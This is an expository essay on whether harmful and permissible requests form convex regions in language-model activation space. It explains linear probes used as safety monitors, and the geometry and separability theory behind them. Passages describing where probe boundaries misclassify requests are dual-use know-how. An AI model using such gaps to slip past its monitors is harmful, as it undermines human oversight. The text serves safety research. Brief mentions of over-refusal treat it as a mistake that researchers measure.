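# Whether harmfulness and permissibility form convex regions in the representation space of language models

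## How a language model represents a request, and what a region is

A large language model, the kind of system behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, turns each request into long lists of numbers, called vectors, and computes its reply from them. The numbers in a vector can serve as coordinates, so each request has a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers in AI safety use that position to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which requires them to assume something about the shape of the area that harmful requests occupy. That area might be a single region with a flat edge, or it might be split into separate pieces or change with the setting in which somebody asks.

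The assumption has practical consequences. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work behind the small classifiers that Google DeepMind runs on the vectors inside Gemini to catch people who want help with cyberattacks. These classifiers need little extra computation, because the model computes the vectors anyway. Harmful requests in this field look much like the everyday work of security engineers, so a badly drawn boundary lets attackers through, blocks engineers, or does both. Another family of methods edits the vectors while the model runs, moving any that fall outside a "safe" region to the nearest point inside it. If the safe region's real shape differs from the one the designers assumed, the edit can spoil a good answer or leave a dangerous one unchanged.

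### From a prompt to a vector

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a stored vector for each. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, worked with open models whose vectors have between 3,584 and 5,120 entries. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to every token's vector twice. An attention module brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens. After it comes a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each token's vector separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, give the rule in a form that comes to this, if one leaves out a rescaling step:

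h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is a token's vector after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is what attention adds at that layer, and m(ℓ) is what the MLP adds. The vector at any layer is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Researchers call this vector an activation, or hidden state, and the space of all possible vectors at one layer is the activation space.

A language model produces one activation vector per token at each layer. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a prompt of twenty tokens yields 640 vectors, or more than 2.6 million numbers. Representing a request as a single vector therefore requires choosing a layer and a token position.

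The position matters because attention in these models lets a token's activation draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. XSTest, a collection of test prompts that Tsatsos uses, contains the pair "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" The first is a routine question about stopping a computer program. The two prompts and their activations are identical up to the word "a", so no detector reading the model at the word "kill" could tell them apart. An activation can draw on the whole request only from the request's last token onward. Chat systems append a few formatting tokens after the user's words, and activations at those tokens can also draw on the whole request. For this reason, Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compare the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the full prompt, and they find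 different information at the two positions.

Many researchers instead pool several positions into one vector. Tsatsos averages the last eight tokens of the prompt, while Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, average over the entire text. An average of activations may not equal any activation the model computed, so averaged vectors and last-token vectors fill different regions, and a finding about the shape of one region may not hold for the other.

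The choice of convention makes a large difference in practice. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) computed the line from the average harmless request to the average harmful one in two ways, first keeping the highest value of each coordinate over the prompt's tokens and then using the last token alone. At the same layer of the same models, the two lines were about 73° apart, where 90° would mean that they had no common component. The layer also matters. In three versions of the Qwen2.5 model, simple linear detectors did much worse between layers 2 and 20 than at a layer Llorente-Saguer had selected for detection. The position also keeps changing as the model writes. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) studied six models that reason at length before they answer, and could tell harmful from harmless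 requests less well in the middle of the reasoning than just before the answer.

### What a linear probe computes

At a fixed layer and position, the model represents each request as one vector h. A linear probe is a classifier with an offset b and a vector w that holds one weight for each coordinate of h. It multiplies each coordinate by its weight, adds up the results and adds b to get the score w·h + b. The probe labels the request harmful if the score is above zero.

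In two dimensions, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1, a request at (2, 1) scores 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, which counts as harmful, and a request at (1, 3) scores 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, which counts as harmless. The points that score zero form a straight line. In 4,096 dimensions, the same equation gives a hyperplane, a flat boundary with one dimension fewer than the space, and w is perpendicular to it. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trains probes of this kind at each layer, each with 2,048 weights and one offset, and treats the weight vector, scaled to length one, as the direction of a moral concept in the model.

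The weights come from labelled examples. A training procedure adjusts w and b until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. Another method, which needs less computation, subtracts the average harmless activation from the average harmful one and uses the difference as w. With either method, the score depends only on an activation's position along w, so two requests can be very far apart in activation space and still get the same score if the difference between their activations is parallel to the boundary.

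An operator can set a probe's threshold at a value other than zero. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold on separate data, with a heavy penalty for false alarms, and also test passing uncertain cases to a full language model. Anthropic's probes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) produce a score at every token as the reply is generated, and average over neighbouring tokens so that one unusual activation doesn't get the whole text flagged. Moving a linear probe's threshold shifts its boundary without changing the boundary's shape, which requires a different classifier. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes two ways to do that. One is to use several probes and flag a text if any of them flags it. The other is to pass the activation through a small network first, which makes the boundary curved.

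A probe that works well shows that the representation contains the information. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* that this does not show that the model uses it. Testing whether it does requires intervening on the model.

### Harmful, refused, forbidden and permissible

Harmful requests and impermissible requests are different sets, though discussions of AI safety often treat them as the same. A probe trained on harmfulness labels may therefore learn a different boundary from one trained on permissibility labels.

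A request is harmful if fulfilling it would help cause harm. For example, a request for an email that impersonates a bank to collect passwords is harmful whether or not the model writes the email.

Refusal is something the model does, and it can refuse a harmless request. Declining to explain how to kill a Python process, for example, is a mistake known as over-refusal. Models also give different reasons for refusing. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) sorts refusals by stated rationale. Most of these appeal to ethics, but 6% cite a policy and 1% cite a lack of ability. A model that declines because it cannot do the task has made no judgement of harm.

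A policy violation exists only relative to a written rule. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that keeps personal data for 400 days under a rule that requires deletion within 90. Without that rule, the same facts no longer violate it, but a detector in the paper's tests still flagged the case. A request can also be forbidden without being harmful. One example in *Blind Refusal* (2026) is a user who wants help getting around a housing policy that does harm by discriminating on the basis of family status.

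A request is permissible if the applicable policy allows it, given who is asking, where, and for what purpose. For example, a security firm's policy for its internal assistant may allow staff who test clients' systems to request working code that exploits a known flaw in a web server, while a public chatbot's policy may forbid the identically worded request from an anonymous visitor.

### Three ways to decide what lies in the region

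Here, a region is the set of activations at a given layer and position that meet a stated criterion for a concept such as "harmful". Researchers use three criteria, which rarely produce the same region.

The most familiar labels come from people, who read a prompt and mark it harmful or not. They mostly agree on clear cases. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) specifically collected prompts that a strong safety classifier had misjudged, and its raters reached a κ of 0.55 on them, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) traces such disagreement to mistakes in carrying out the task, ambiguous instructions and differences in values. More careful raters would avoid the mistakes, and better instructions would remove some of the ambiguity, but where values differ, there may be two defensible regions.

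Another way to classify prompts is to run them and see how the model responds. Because outputs vary from run to run, this needs repetition and a rule for mixed results. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) sampled 25 outputs per prompt, counted a prompt as refused or accepted only if at least 80% of the outputs clearly went that way, and discarded the rest. This gives two clean groups but leaves out the prompts on which the model is inconsistent, which would presumably be the most informative about the edge of the region. Prompts can also be classified by whether the model's response was harmful, instead of whether it refused. On 1,050 exchanges in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), the label on the prompt matched an automated judge's label of the exchange only 63% of the time, with a κ of 0.27. Under any behavioural criterion, different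 models will have different regions, even when given the same prompts.

A trained probe can also define the region, as everything on the positive side of its boundary. A linear probe always produces a flat boundary, even if the examples that humans labeled positive form a dozen separate clusters. The probe may also disagree with the labels. Probes that Tsatsos trained flagged between 29% and 42% of a set of prompts that sound alarming but that the makers of the benchmark had classed as safe.

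Human labels, probes and behaviour also differ in which vectors they cover. Human labels attach to prompts, so they apply only to activations that some prompt produces, and any claim about the space between those points is an inference. A probe scores every vector in the space, including vectors that no text would ever produce. Behaviour falls somewhere in the middle, since a researcher can overwrite an activation with a chosen vector while the model runs and see whether the model then refuses.

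Suppose four out of five raters call the borderline request "How do I open a pin tumbler lock without the key?" harmless, with hobbyists and locked-out tenants in mind. The model refuses it in 15 of 25 runs, and a probe gives it a score slightly above zero. Its activation is then outside the harmful region by human labels but inside it by the probe. By the model's behaviour, the request counts as refused under a simple majority but is excluded from the data under the 80% rule. These criteria can disagree without any measurement error, so the statement "the harmful region is convex" has no definite meaning until the criterion, layer and position are specified.

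### The candidate shapes

A region is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. The simplest hypothesis is that harmful requests form one convex region. Harmful requests about fraud, weapons and hacking would then all lie in that region, with no harmless requests on the segments between them. The region's boundary might be flat, in which case one linear probe could capture the region exactly. The boundary might instead be rounded or have several flat faces. The region could still be convex, but a single linear probe could not capture it exactly.

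The region might instead consist of several pieces. Requests for poisons could lie in one place and requests for explosives in another, with ordinary chemistry homework in between. No single hyperplane could then separate the harmful requests from the homework, because any hyperplane with both harmful pieces on one side would have the homework on that side too.

Finally, the region might shift with context, as the request for exploit code suggests. If the operator's instructions appear in the prompt before the request, attention can carry them into the request's activation. The security tester's and the anonymous visitor's requests may then have different activations, and one fixed region could contain the visitor's request and exclude the tester's. But some context never enters the prompt, such as a login check the model can't access or the law of the country where the user lives. Both requests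 then produce the same activation, and no fixed region of any shape can classify both correctly. A monitor would then need a separate boundary for each setting, or information besides the activation.

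## Convex sets, linear separability and half-spaces

Convexity is a property of one region, while linear separability is a property of two sets of points, usually the labelled examples in a dataset. Either can hold without the other. A linear probe can classify every example correctly even if the harmful region is in several separate pieces, and it can fail even if the harmful region is a ball, which is convex.

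### Convex sets, half-spaces and hulls

Makarychev, in *Convexity*, puts the definition of a convex set S in symbols: for every two points x and y in S and every number t between 0 and 1, the point

tx + (1−t)y

also belongs to S. As t runs from 0 to 1, this point travels along the straight segment from y to x. A disc, a triangle and the whole plane are convex. A ring is not, because segments cross its hole, and neither is a pair of separate discs.

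Any intersection of convex sets is convex. If x and y lie in the intersection, they lie in each of the sets, so each set contains the segment between them, and therefore the intersection does too. A union of convex sets may not be convex, as the two discs show. Suppose a written policy forbids requests that both concern weapons and ask for instructions. If each condition picks out a convex region, the forbidden region is also convex. If the policy instead forbids requests that meet either condition, the forbidden region may be nonconvex.

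Border (2016), in *Separating Hyperplane Theorems*, writes a hyperplane as p·x = α, with a nonzero vector p and a number α. The points with p·x ≥ α form a closed half-space, and those with p·x > α form an open one. A linear probe that flags activations with a score above zero therefore flags an open half-space. To see that this set is convex, write s(h) = w·h + b for the probe's score and work out the score of a point between x and y:

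s(tx + (1−t)y) = t·s(x) + (1−t)·s(y)

The score of any point on a line segment is a weighted average of the scores at its two ends. If both ends score above zero, so does every point between them.

A polytope, in the sense common in the safety literature, is an intersection of finitely many half-spaces, so it is convex. If an operator flags a text whenever any of several probes fires, the unflagged activations are those on the negative side of every probe, so they form a polytope. The flagged activations form a union of half-spaces, which is usually not convex.

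A convex cone is a convex set that contains αx for every point x in the set and every α ≥ 0. Whether a nonzero activation belongs to a cone depends on its direction from the origin, not its length. If a probe has no offset, each side is a convex cone when the boundary is included. With a nonzero offset, neither side is a cone. The example probe with w = (2, −1) and b = −1 flags the point (2, 1) but not (0.5, 0.25), which has the same direction and a quarter of the length.

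The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it. The hull of three points that are not on one line is a filled triangle. Makarychev proves that the hull consists of exactly the weighted averages of points in the set, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The average of a collection of harmful activations therefore lies in their hull, but it could lie outside the harmful region, for example in the hole if that region were a ring.

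Hulls in high dimensions are also hard to explore. By Carathéodory's theorem, which Makarychev also proves, any point of a hull in d dimensions is a weighted average of at most d+1 points of the original set. In 4,096 dimensions, some points of a hull may need all 4,097. A researcher who checks only the segments between pairs of sampled requests therefore covers a small part of the hull.

### Degrees of harmfulness

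Harmfulness comes in degrees, and most detectors output a number before anyone sets a threshold. The graded counterpart of convexity is quasi-concavity. A function f is quasi-concave if, for all x and y and every t between 0 and 1,

f(tx + (1−t)y) ≥ min(f(x), f(y))

In words, a point between two others is at least as harmful as the less harmful of the two. If x and y both score at least c, then so does every point between them, so the set of activations scoring at least c is convex for any threshold c. Conversely, if all these sets are convex, setting c to the lower of f(x) and f(y) gives back the inequality. If the score is quasi-concave, an operator can therefore raise or lower the threshold and the flagged region will stay convex.

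A linear score is quasi-concave, because a weighted average is never below the smaller of the two numbers that go into it. Converting the score into a probability changes nothing, since the conversion keeps the order of the scores. Tull, Shaikh and colleagues (2023), in *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts*, use a stronger condition in a formal model of concepts that builds on Peter Gärdenfors's proposal that concepts are convex regions. They let C(z), a number from 0 to 1, express how well an instance z fits a concept, and require

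C(pz + (1−p)z′) ≥ C(z)^p · C(z′)^(1−p)

for every p between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is a weighted geometric mean of the two degrees, which is never less than the smaller one, so every function that meets this condition is quasi-concave. Their main example is the bell-shaped Gaussian function, which peaks at a typical instance and falls off in all directions.

The sum of two quasi-concave functions may not be quasi-concave. Take two bell curves on a line, each with height 1 and standard deviation 1, centred at 0 and 10. Their sum is about 1 at either centre but only about 0.0000075 at 5, so the points that score at least 0.5 form two separate intervals. A detector that uses the higher of two scores can also pick out two separate regions. Using the lower of two quasi-concave scores avoids this, because the points that reach a given threshold are then the intersection of two convex sets,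 which is convex.

### If both sides are convex, the boundary is flat

If harmfulness is a quasi-concave function on the representation space, the set of points at or above any given level of harmfulness is convex, but the set below that level need not be. Requiring both sets to be convex is very restrictive.

Let H be the harmful region of the activation space, and let P, the permissible region, be the rest of the space. Suppose that both are convex and nonempty. For any two disjoint, nonempty convex sets in a finite-dimensional space, the separating hyperplane theorem guarantees a hyperplane with one set on each side, though either set may touch it. H and P are disjoint, so there are a nonzero vector p and a number α such that p·x ≥ α for every x in H and p·x ≤ α for every x in P. Border first proves a version of the theorem for sets with a gap between them, using a hyperplane perpendicular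 to the line joining their two closest points.

Any point with p·x > α lies outside P, and since H and P together fill the space, it belongs to H. Likewise, every point with p·x < α belongs to P. The two regions are therefore the two sides of the hyperplane, leaving open only which region the points exactly on it belong to.

Those points can be divided in more than one way. In Border's example, the boundary is a horizontal line in the plane. One set contains everything below the line and the line's left half, and the other contains everything above it and the right half. If the origin is added to either set, the two sets fill the plane and both are convex, but neither is an open or a closed half-space. A convex set with a convex complement is called a hemispace, a term that *Characterization of Tropical Hemispaces by (P,R)-Decompositions* (Katz, Nitica and Sergeev, 2012) extends to other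 kinds of geometry. H and P each meet the hyperplane in a convex set, so the same argument applies inside the hyperplane, with one dimension fewer, and can be repeated until no points remain to divide. *Concrete Semispaces and Lexicographic Separation of Convex Sets* (Moore, 1973) restates a theorem by Victor Klee that has this layered structure, for the largest convex sets that avoid a given point. The division of the boundary has a negligible effect on a detector, since the hyperplane has no volume and almost no activation will land exactly on it.

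"Harmful" and "permissible" can thus both be convex over the whole activation space only if a flat boundary divides them. If the boundary bends anywhere, at most one side is convex, as when a ball is convex but the space around it is not. Sometimes neither side is convex, as with a ring and its complement.

The argument holds only if the two regions fill the space. If some activations belong to neither, perhaps because no prompt produces them, both regions can be convex and have curved edges, like two discs with a gap between them. A hyperplane then fits in the gap, so one linear probe classifies every labelled activation correctly. But the half-space it classifies as harmful is much larger than the harmful disc, and the labels provide no basis for its classifications of activations outside both regions.

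Dividing harm into kinds also changes the result. The supplement to *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* proves that if a classifier computes one linear score per class and picks the highest, every class has a convex region. A class's region is where its score beats each of the others. Each comparison defines a half-space, and the region is the intersection of these half-spaces. If the classes are fraud, weapons, hacking and permissible, all four regions are therefore convex. The harmful region as a whole is the union of the first three, which, apart from ties, is everything outside the permissible region. By the theorem above, the harmful region is convex only if the permissible region is a half-space. Finding that each kind of harm occupies a convex region would therefore not show whether harm in general does.

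### Three points in a plane

The smallest example of a failure needs three requests and two dimensions. Put harmful requests at (2, 0) and (0, 2) and a benign one at (1, 1), exactly halfway between them. For a probe with weights w₁ and w₂ and offset b, the scores are:

| Request | Position | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (2, 0) | 2w₁ + b |
| Harmful | (0, 2) | 2w₂ + b |
| Benign | (1, 1) | w₁ + w₂ + b |

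The benign request's score is the average of the two harmful requests' scores, so if both of those are positive, the benign score is positive too. A linear probe can therefore classify at most two of the three requests correctly, however it is trained. For example, the score x − y − 1 is positive for the harmful request at (2, 0) and negative for the benign one, but it is also negative for the harmful request at (0, 2).

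Any region that contains both harmful points but not their midpoint is nonconvex. The permissible region may still be convex. For example, it could be the diagonal strip where x and y differ by at most 1, with a harmful half-space on either side. Two probes, with scores x − y − 1 and y − x − 1, then classify all three requests correctly if the operator flags a request whenever either score is positive.

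### What separable samples reveal about regions

The probe fails in this example because the benign point lies in the convex hull of the harmful ones. In general, a hyperplane can separate two finite samples without error exactly when their convex hulls do not intersect.

If a hyperplane divides the samples, their hulls do not meet. Each sample lies in its own open half-space, which is convex and so contains the sample's hull, and the two half-spaces do not meet. Conversely, suppose the hulls do not meet. The hull of a finite sample is closed and bounded. Makarychev proves that any two disjoint, closed and bounded convex sets have a hyperplane strictly between them, and this hyperplane divides the samples.

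The rule applies to the sampled points and their hulls, but the regions those points came from can have almost any shape. Suppose harmful requests occupy two distant discs, both above a certain line, and ordinary requests fill the rest of the plane. If all the ordinary requests in the dataset come from below the line, a linear probe scores 100% on it, even though the harmful region is in two pieces and the probe flags every ordinary request between them. Conversely, if the harmful region is a single disc and the dataset includes ordinary requests from all around it, no line can separate the harmful samples from the ordinary ones, even though the harmful region is convex.

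Failure to separate the samples is more informative than success. If both regions were convex, each would contain the convex hull of its own sample, and the hulls would be disjoint because the regions are. If the hulls overlap, at least one region is nonconvex, provided the labels are right, since a single mislabelled request in the midst of the harmful ones also makes the hulls overlap.

### Why separability is cheap in high dimensions

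In a space with thousands of dimensions, the hulls rarely overlap in samples of the usual size. If we add a third coordinate to the example, the harmful requests can stay at (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0) while the benign one shifts slightly to (1, 1, 0.1). A probe with the score 0.05 − z then gives both harmful requests 0.05 and the benign one −0.05, so it makes no errors, even though the shift might be meaningless noise. Each further dimension is another direction in which a small shift can make the classes separable.

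Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, stated how many opportunities there are. Take n points in d dimensions and label each one harmful or harmless, which can be done in 2ⁿ ways. Assume that the points are in general position: no three lie on one line, no four in one plane, and so on up through the dimensions of the space. The number of labellings that some hyperplane separates is then

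L(n, d) = 2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d)]

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m, and is zero if k is larger than m. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the count for hyperplanes through the origin. Allowing an offset, as a probe does, has the same effect as adding one dimension, which gives the form above.

The derivation adds one point at a time. Each separable labelling of the first n points extends to at least one separable labelling of n+1 points, because the new point can take the label of whichever side it falls on. If the dividing hyperplane can pass through the new point, shifting the hyperplane slightly one way or the other gives the point either label, so the old labelling extends to two new ones. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so L(n, d−1) labellings extend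 in two ways. Therefore L(n+1, d) = L(n, d) + L(n, d−1), and applying this rule repeatedly gives the formula.

For four points in a plane, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 linearly separable labellings out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are those that give one label to one pair of diagonally opposite corners and the other label to the other pair.

When n is at most d+1, the bracket contains every nonzero term, the terms add up to 2ⁿ⁻¹, and L(n, d) equals 2ⁿ. Every labelling is then separable. A researcher with 600 requests in general position, represented by activations of 4,096 numbers, could assign the labels by tossing a coin, and some hyperplane would still divide the "harmful" from the "harmless" ones perfectly. The same holds for all of the roughly 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ ways to label them. The guarantee extends to 4,097 points and no further, since by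 Radon's theorem any d+2 points in d dimensions have at least one labelling that no hyperplane separates. But most labellings remain separable well past that limit:

| Points in 4,096 dimensions | Share of labellings that a hyperplane separates |
|---|---|
| 4,097 or fewer | all |
| 8,000 | over 98% |
| 8,194 | exactly half |
| 9,000 | less than one in a quadrillion |

Perfect accuracy on 600 training requests is therefore no evidence about harmfulness. 37steps' *curse of dimensionality* explains that because such a plane exists even for random labels, there is no reason to expect it to predict the labels of new objects. Accuracy on held-out requests, which were not used in training, is more informative. A probe trained on coin-toss labels gets about half of them right, so if a probe gets 97% right, the training examples contained a real pattern that a hyperplane can follow.

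High held-out accuracy shows only that a half-space agrees with the labels on most requests of the kind the researcher collected. The harmful region itself may not be a half-space. If 1% of the collected requests lie in a harmless pocket between two harmful clusters, a probe that misclassifies the entire pocket loses only one percentage point of accuracy. If the dataset contains no requests from the pocket, the probe's errors there don't lower its test accuracy at all, even if many users later send such requests.

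### Which space a claim is about

Convexity depends on straight segments, so it survives operations that keep segments straight. An affine map is one of the form f(x) = Ax + b, with a fixed matrix A and a fixed vector b. It satisfies

f(tx + (1−t)y) = t·f(x) + (1−t)·f(y)

because A acts on x and y separately and the two shares of b, tb and (1−t)b, add up to b. The map therefore carries each segment onto the segment between the images of its ends, and the image of a convex set is convex. Rotating activations, subtracting their mean and dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation are all affine, so none of these common preparations can create or destroy convexity. They also preserve separability, since they can be undone by another affine map.

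Dropping coordinates is also an affine map, but it cannot be inverted. It keeps convex sets convex, as eCampusOntario's *Convex Sets* notes for projection onto a subspace, though it can make disjoint sets overlap. In the example above, dropping the third coordinate puts the benign request back on the segment between the harmful ones.

Nonlinear maps can bend segments. The map that sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²) turns the straight segment from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) into an arc of a parabola, which is not convex. A more common nonlinear map scales every activation to length one, which researchers do when they compare only directions. In the planar example, this moves the harmful requests to (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the benign one to about (0.71, 0.71), which is no longer between them. The score 1.2 − x − y is now 0.2 for both harmful requests and about −0.21 for the benign one, so a line separates requests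 that no line could separate before the rescaling. Keeping the highest value of each coordinate over a prompt's tokens, one of the two methods Llorente-Saguer compared, is also not affine. A claim that a region is convex must therefore specify the preprocessing.

Some substitutes for convexity are even more fragile. Graph convexity replaces straight segments with shortest paths through neighbouring data points. Its value stays the same when a map preserves all distances or scales them all equally, but stretching a single coordinate can change which points are neighbours.

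A region that is convex at one layer of a model may be nonconvex at the next, or the reverse, because the computation between layers is nonlinear. The model rescales each vector by an amount that depends on the vector, and the MLP applies a further nonlinear transformation. Only the last step allows a general guarantee. The model computes a linear score for every possible next token from its final, rescaled vector, so the proof for classifiers with linear scores applies. In every model built this way, the set of final vectors for which "Sorry" is the highest-scoring next token is convex, although the set of activations ten layers earlier that lead to that token can have any number of separate pieces.

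## Whether human concepts, and moral ones in particular, are convex

The best-known reason to expect the activations of harmful requests to form a convex region comes from research on human concepts. Peter Gärdenfors, a cognitive scientist at Lund University, holds that the concepts people find natural correspond to convex regions of a mental space. If "harmful" is such a concept, and if a model trained on human writing arranges its activations in a similar way, the harmful region could be convex too. Both conditions are open to doubt, philosophers dispute the argument about human concepts, and no theorem guarantees that the harmful region is convex.

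### Conceptual spaces

Gärdenfors (2004), in *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation*, calls the axes of a conceptual space quality dimensions. Many of them come from perception. The dimensions of colour, for example, are hue, intensity and brightness. Each shade is a point in the space, and similar shades are closer together, so navy blue is closer to sky blue than to brick red.

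Hernández-Conde's *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces* sets out the rest of the theory before attacking it. Some dimensions are integral, which means that assigning a value on one requires assigning values on the others. For example, a colour with a hue must also have a brightness. A set of integral dimensions that is separable from all other dimensions forms a domain, such as colour or taste. A natural property, such as "red", is a convex region of one domain. A natural concept, such as "apple", combines regions from several domains, with weights for how much each domain matters and information about how the regions are related.

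Gärdenfors chose convexity over two weaker conditions. A region is connected if a continuous path inside it joins any two of its points. It is star-shaped if the straight segments from some central point to every other point stay inside it. A five-pointed star is star-shaped but not convex, because the segment between two neighbouring tips leaves the star.

The thesis covers only natural concepts, a restriction Gärdenfors (2024) repeats in *Applications of Convexity in Semantics for Natural Language*. The restriction matters because of a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, which Scholz (2023) discusses in *Conceptual Spaces*. In a simple version, a thing is "grue" if it is green before a certain date and blue after it. Every emerald examined before that date fits "grue" as well as it fits "green", yet nobody expects emeralds to turn blue. Gärdenfors answers that people can safely generalise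 with convex concepts, and that "grue" isn't convex. If colour and time are the axes, a green just before the date and a slightly greenish blue long after it are both grue, but the point halfway between them can be a green after the date, which is not grue.

### The argument from prototypes

People treat some members of a category as better examples than others. Robins seem more typical birds than eagles, and eagles more typical than chickens. Prototype theories explain this by giving each concept a best example, the prototype. If a person stores one prototype per concept, assigns each new thing to the concept with the nearest prototype, and measures nearness by straight-line (Euclidean) distance, then every concept's region is convex.

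To see why, take two prototypes p and q. A point x is at least as close to p as to q when |x−p|² ≤ |x−q|². Multiplying out both sides and cancelling |x|² leaves

2(q−p)·x ≤ |q|² − |p|²

which is a linear condition on x. The rule is therefore a special case of the classifier that computes one linear score per class and picks the highest, with p·x − |p|²/2 as the score for prototype p, and each region is a polytope. Mathematicians call such a region a Voronoi cell, and the division of the whole space into cells a Voronoi tessellation.

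Hernández-Conde accepts this geometry but disputes the assumption about distance. City-block distance adds up the differences on each dimension, like a walk along a street grid. Suppose prototype A is at (0, 0) and prototype B is at (8, 4). The point (5, 0) is 5 from A and 7 from B, and the point (1, 8) is 9 from A and 11 from B, so both belong to A. Their midpoint (3, 4) is 7 from A and 5 from B, so it belongs to B, and A's region is therefore nonconvex.

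City-block and Euclidean distance belong to one family of distance measures, with exponents of 1 and 2 respectively. Hernández-Conde cites experiments from 1972 in which the best exponent for integral dimensions was 1.7, and draws the resulting cells, which have curved borders. Because 1.7 is close to 2, the borders presumably curve only slightly. Convexity is therefore no longer guaranteed, but the result gives little reason to think that ordinary concepts are far from convex.

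His other objection applies even if distances are Euclidean. Someone who has met hundreds of dogs and very few foxes may tend to classify a doubtful animal as a dog. Hernández-Conde models this by multiplying the distance to each prototype by a weight, such as 1 + 1/n for a concept learned from n examples. A person who has seen one fox gives foxes a weight of 2, while the weight for dogs is close to 1. If the dog prototype is at (0, 0) and the fox prototype is at (3, 0), the fox region is a disc of radius 2 around (4, 0), and everything outside it is classified as a dog. The dog region has a hole, so it isn't convex. It isn't even star-shaped around its prototype, because the straight path from there to a dog at (10, 0) passes through the fox region. Hernández-Conde says that whether people weight concepts this way is a question for psychologists.

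With equal weights, prototypes do guarantee star-shaped regions. Hernández-Conde proves this for every Minkowski distance with an exponent of at least 1, including city-block and Euclidean distance. Suppose an object O belongs with prototype P, and A lies on the segment between them. If another prototype Q were closer to A than P is, the route from O through A to Q would be shorter than the distance from O to P, and O would belong with Q instead. So A belongs with P as well.

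Star-shaped regions can explain why people judge robins to be more typical birds than chickens just as well as convex regions can, because typicality can fall with distance from the centre in either. The difference would matter to anyone who edits activations, because moving a point in a star-shaped region straight towards the centre keeps it in the region, but the average of two points in the region may fall outside it.

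### Learning, colour and communication

Gärdenfors also argues that convex concepts save mental effort. In Hernández-Conde's reconstruction, the argument has two premises. The first is that convex regions make a Voronoi tessellation possible. The second is that a tessellation saves effort, because a person can learn from a few examples, remember only the prototypes, and compare new things with those. Convexity would therefore explain why people learn concepts so easily. Hernández-Conde agrees that a tessellation saves effort but attributes this to the prototypes, because they save the same effort when city-block distance makes the cells non-convex.

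Convexity does reduce the number of examples needed to learn a concept in one way. If two examples belong to a convex concept, so does every point between them, whereas in a star-shaped region we can infer only that the points between an example and the centre belong. But a learner can use this only if it already expects concepts to be convex.

The best evidence for convexity comes from studies of how people name colours, which Gärdenfors cites along with similar work on vowels. The regions in these studies look convex. Hernández-Conde answers that these are all perceptual domains and that abstract ones may work differently, which Gärdenfors has acknowledged. This seems to be the most serious objection for harm, because researchers know the dimensions of colour and can show people any shade between two others, but they have no agreed list of the dimensions of harm.

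Attempts to derive the Euclidean metric from other principles tend to be circular. Gärdenfors applies his definitions to integral dimensions, for which Euclidean distance is supposed to be right, but he also classifies dimensions as integral when Euclidean distance fits the data best. He cites work by Gerhard Jäger in which convex categories emerge from the cultural evolution of language, but Hernández-Conde replies that Jäger assumed Euclidean distance from the start. Strößner, in *Natural concepts in conceptual spaces*, credits Jäger with establishing convexity for properties such as colours, but finds his argument hard to apply to most nouns, which cover several domains.

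*Semantics, conceptual spaces, and the meeting of minds* (Warglien and Gärdenfors, 2013) gives a different argument based on communication. Two speakers may have different conceptual spaces, and conversation maps points of one space to points of the other. The speakers agree on a meaning when they reach a fixpoint, a point that the mapping leaves unchanged. Warglien and Gärdenfors argue that such agreement is generally possible if concepts are convex.

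By Brouwer's theorem, the classic result of this kind, any continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex region to itself has a fixpoint. This can fail for a ring, since a quarter turn moves every point of it. However, the theorem also holds for any region that a continuous deformation can turn into a convex one, such as a crescent. The argument therefore gives some reason to expect concepts to have no holes, but no reason to expect them to be convex rather than crescent-shaped.

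Gärdenfors replied to Hernández-Conde in *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces* (2019). He grants some of the points but says that the criticism rests on a misunderstanding. He proposed convexity as an empirical thesis, so it is no defect that it could be false. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it means that we have to measure the shape of a particular concept because we can't infer it from the theory alone.

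### Whether "harmful request" is a natural concept

Some everyday concepts are hard to reconcile with the claim that concepts are convex. Swans are black or white, and Hernández-Conde points out that any path through colour space from one to the other passes through colours that swans don't have. Apples raise the same problem, since they are red or green and orange lies in between. Gärdenfors's definition of a concept as a bundle of convex regions could perhaps accommodate both cases if it allowed two regions in the same domain. Each region would then be convex, but the concept as a whole could still be disconnected.

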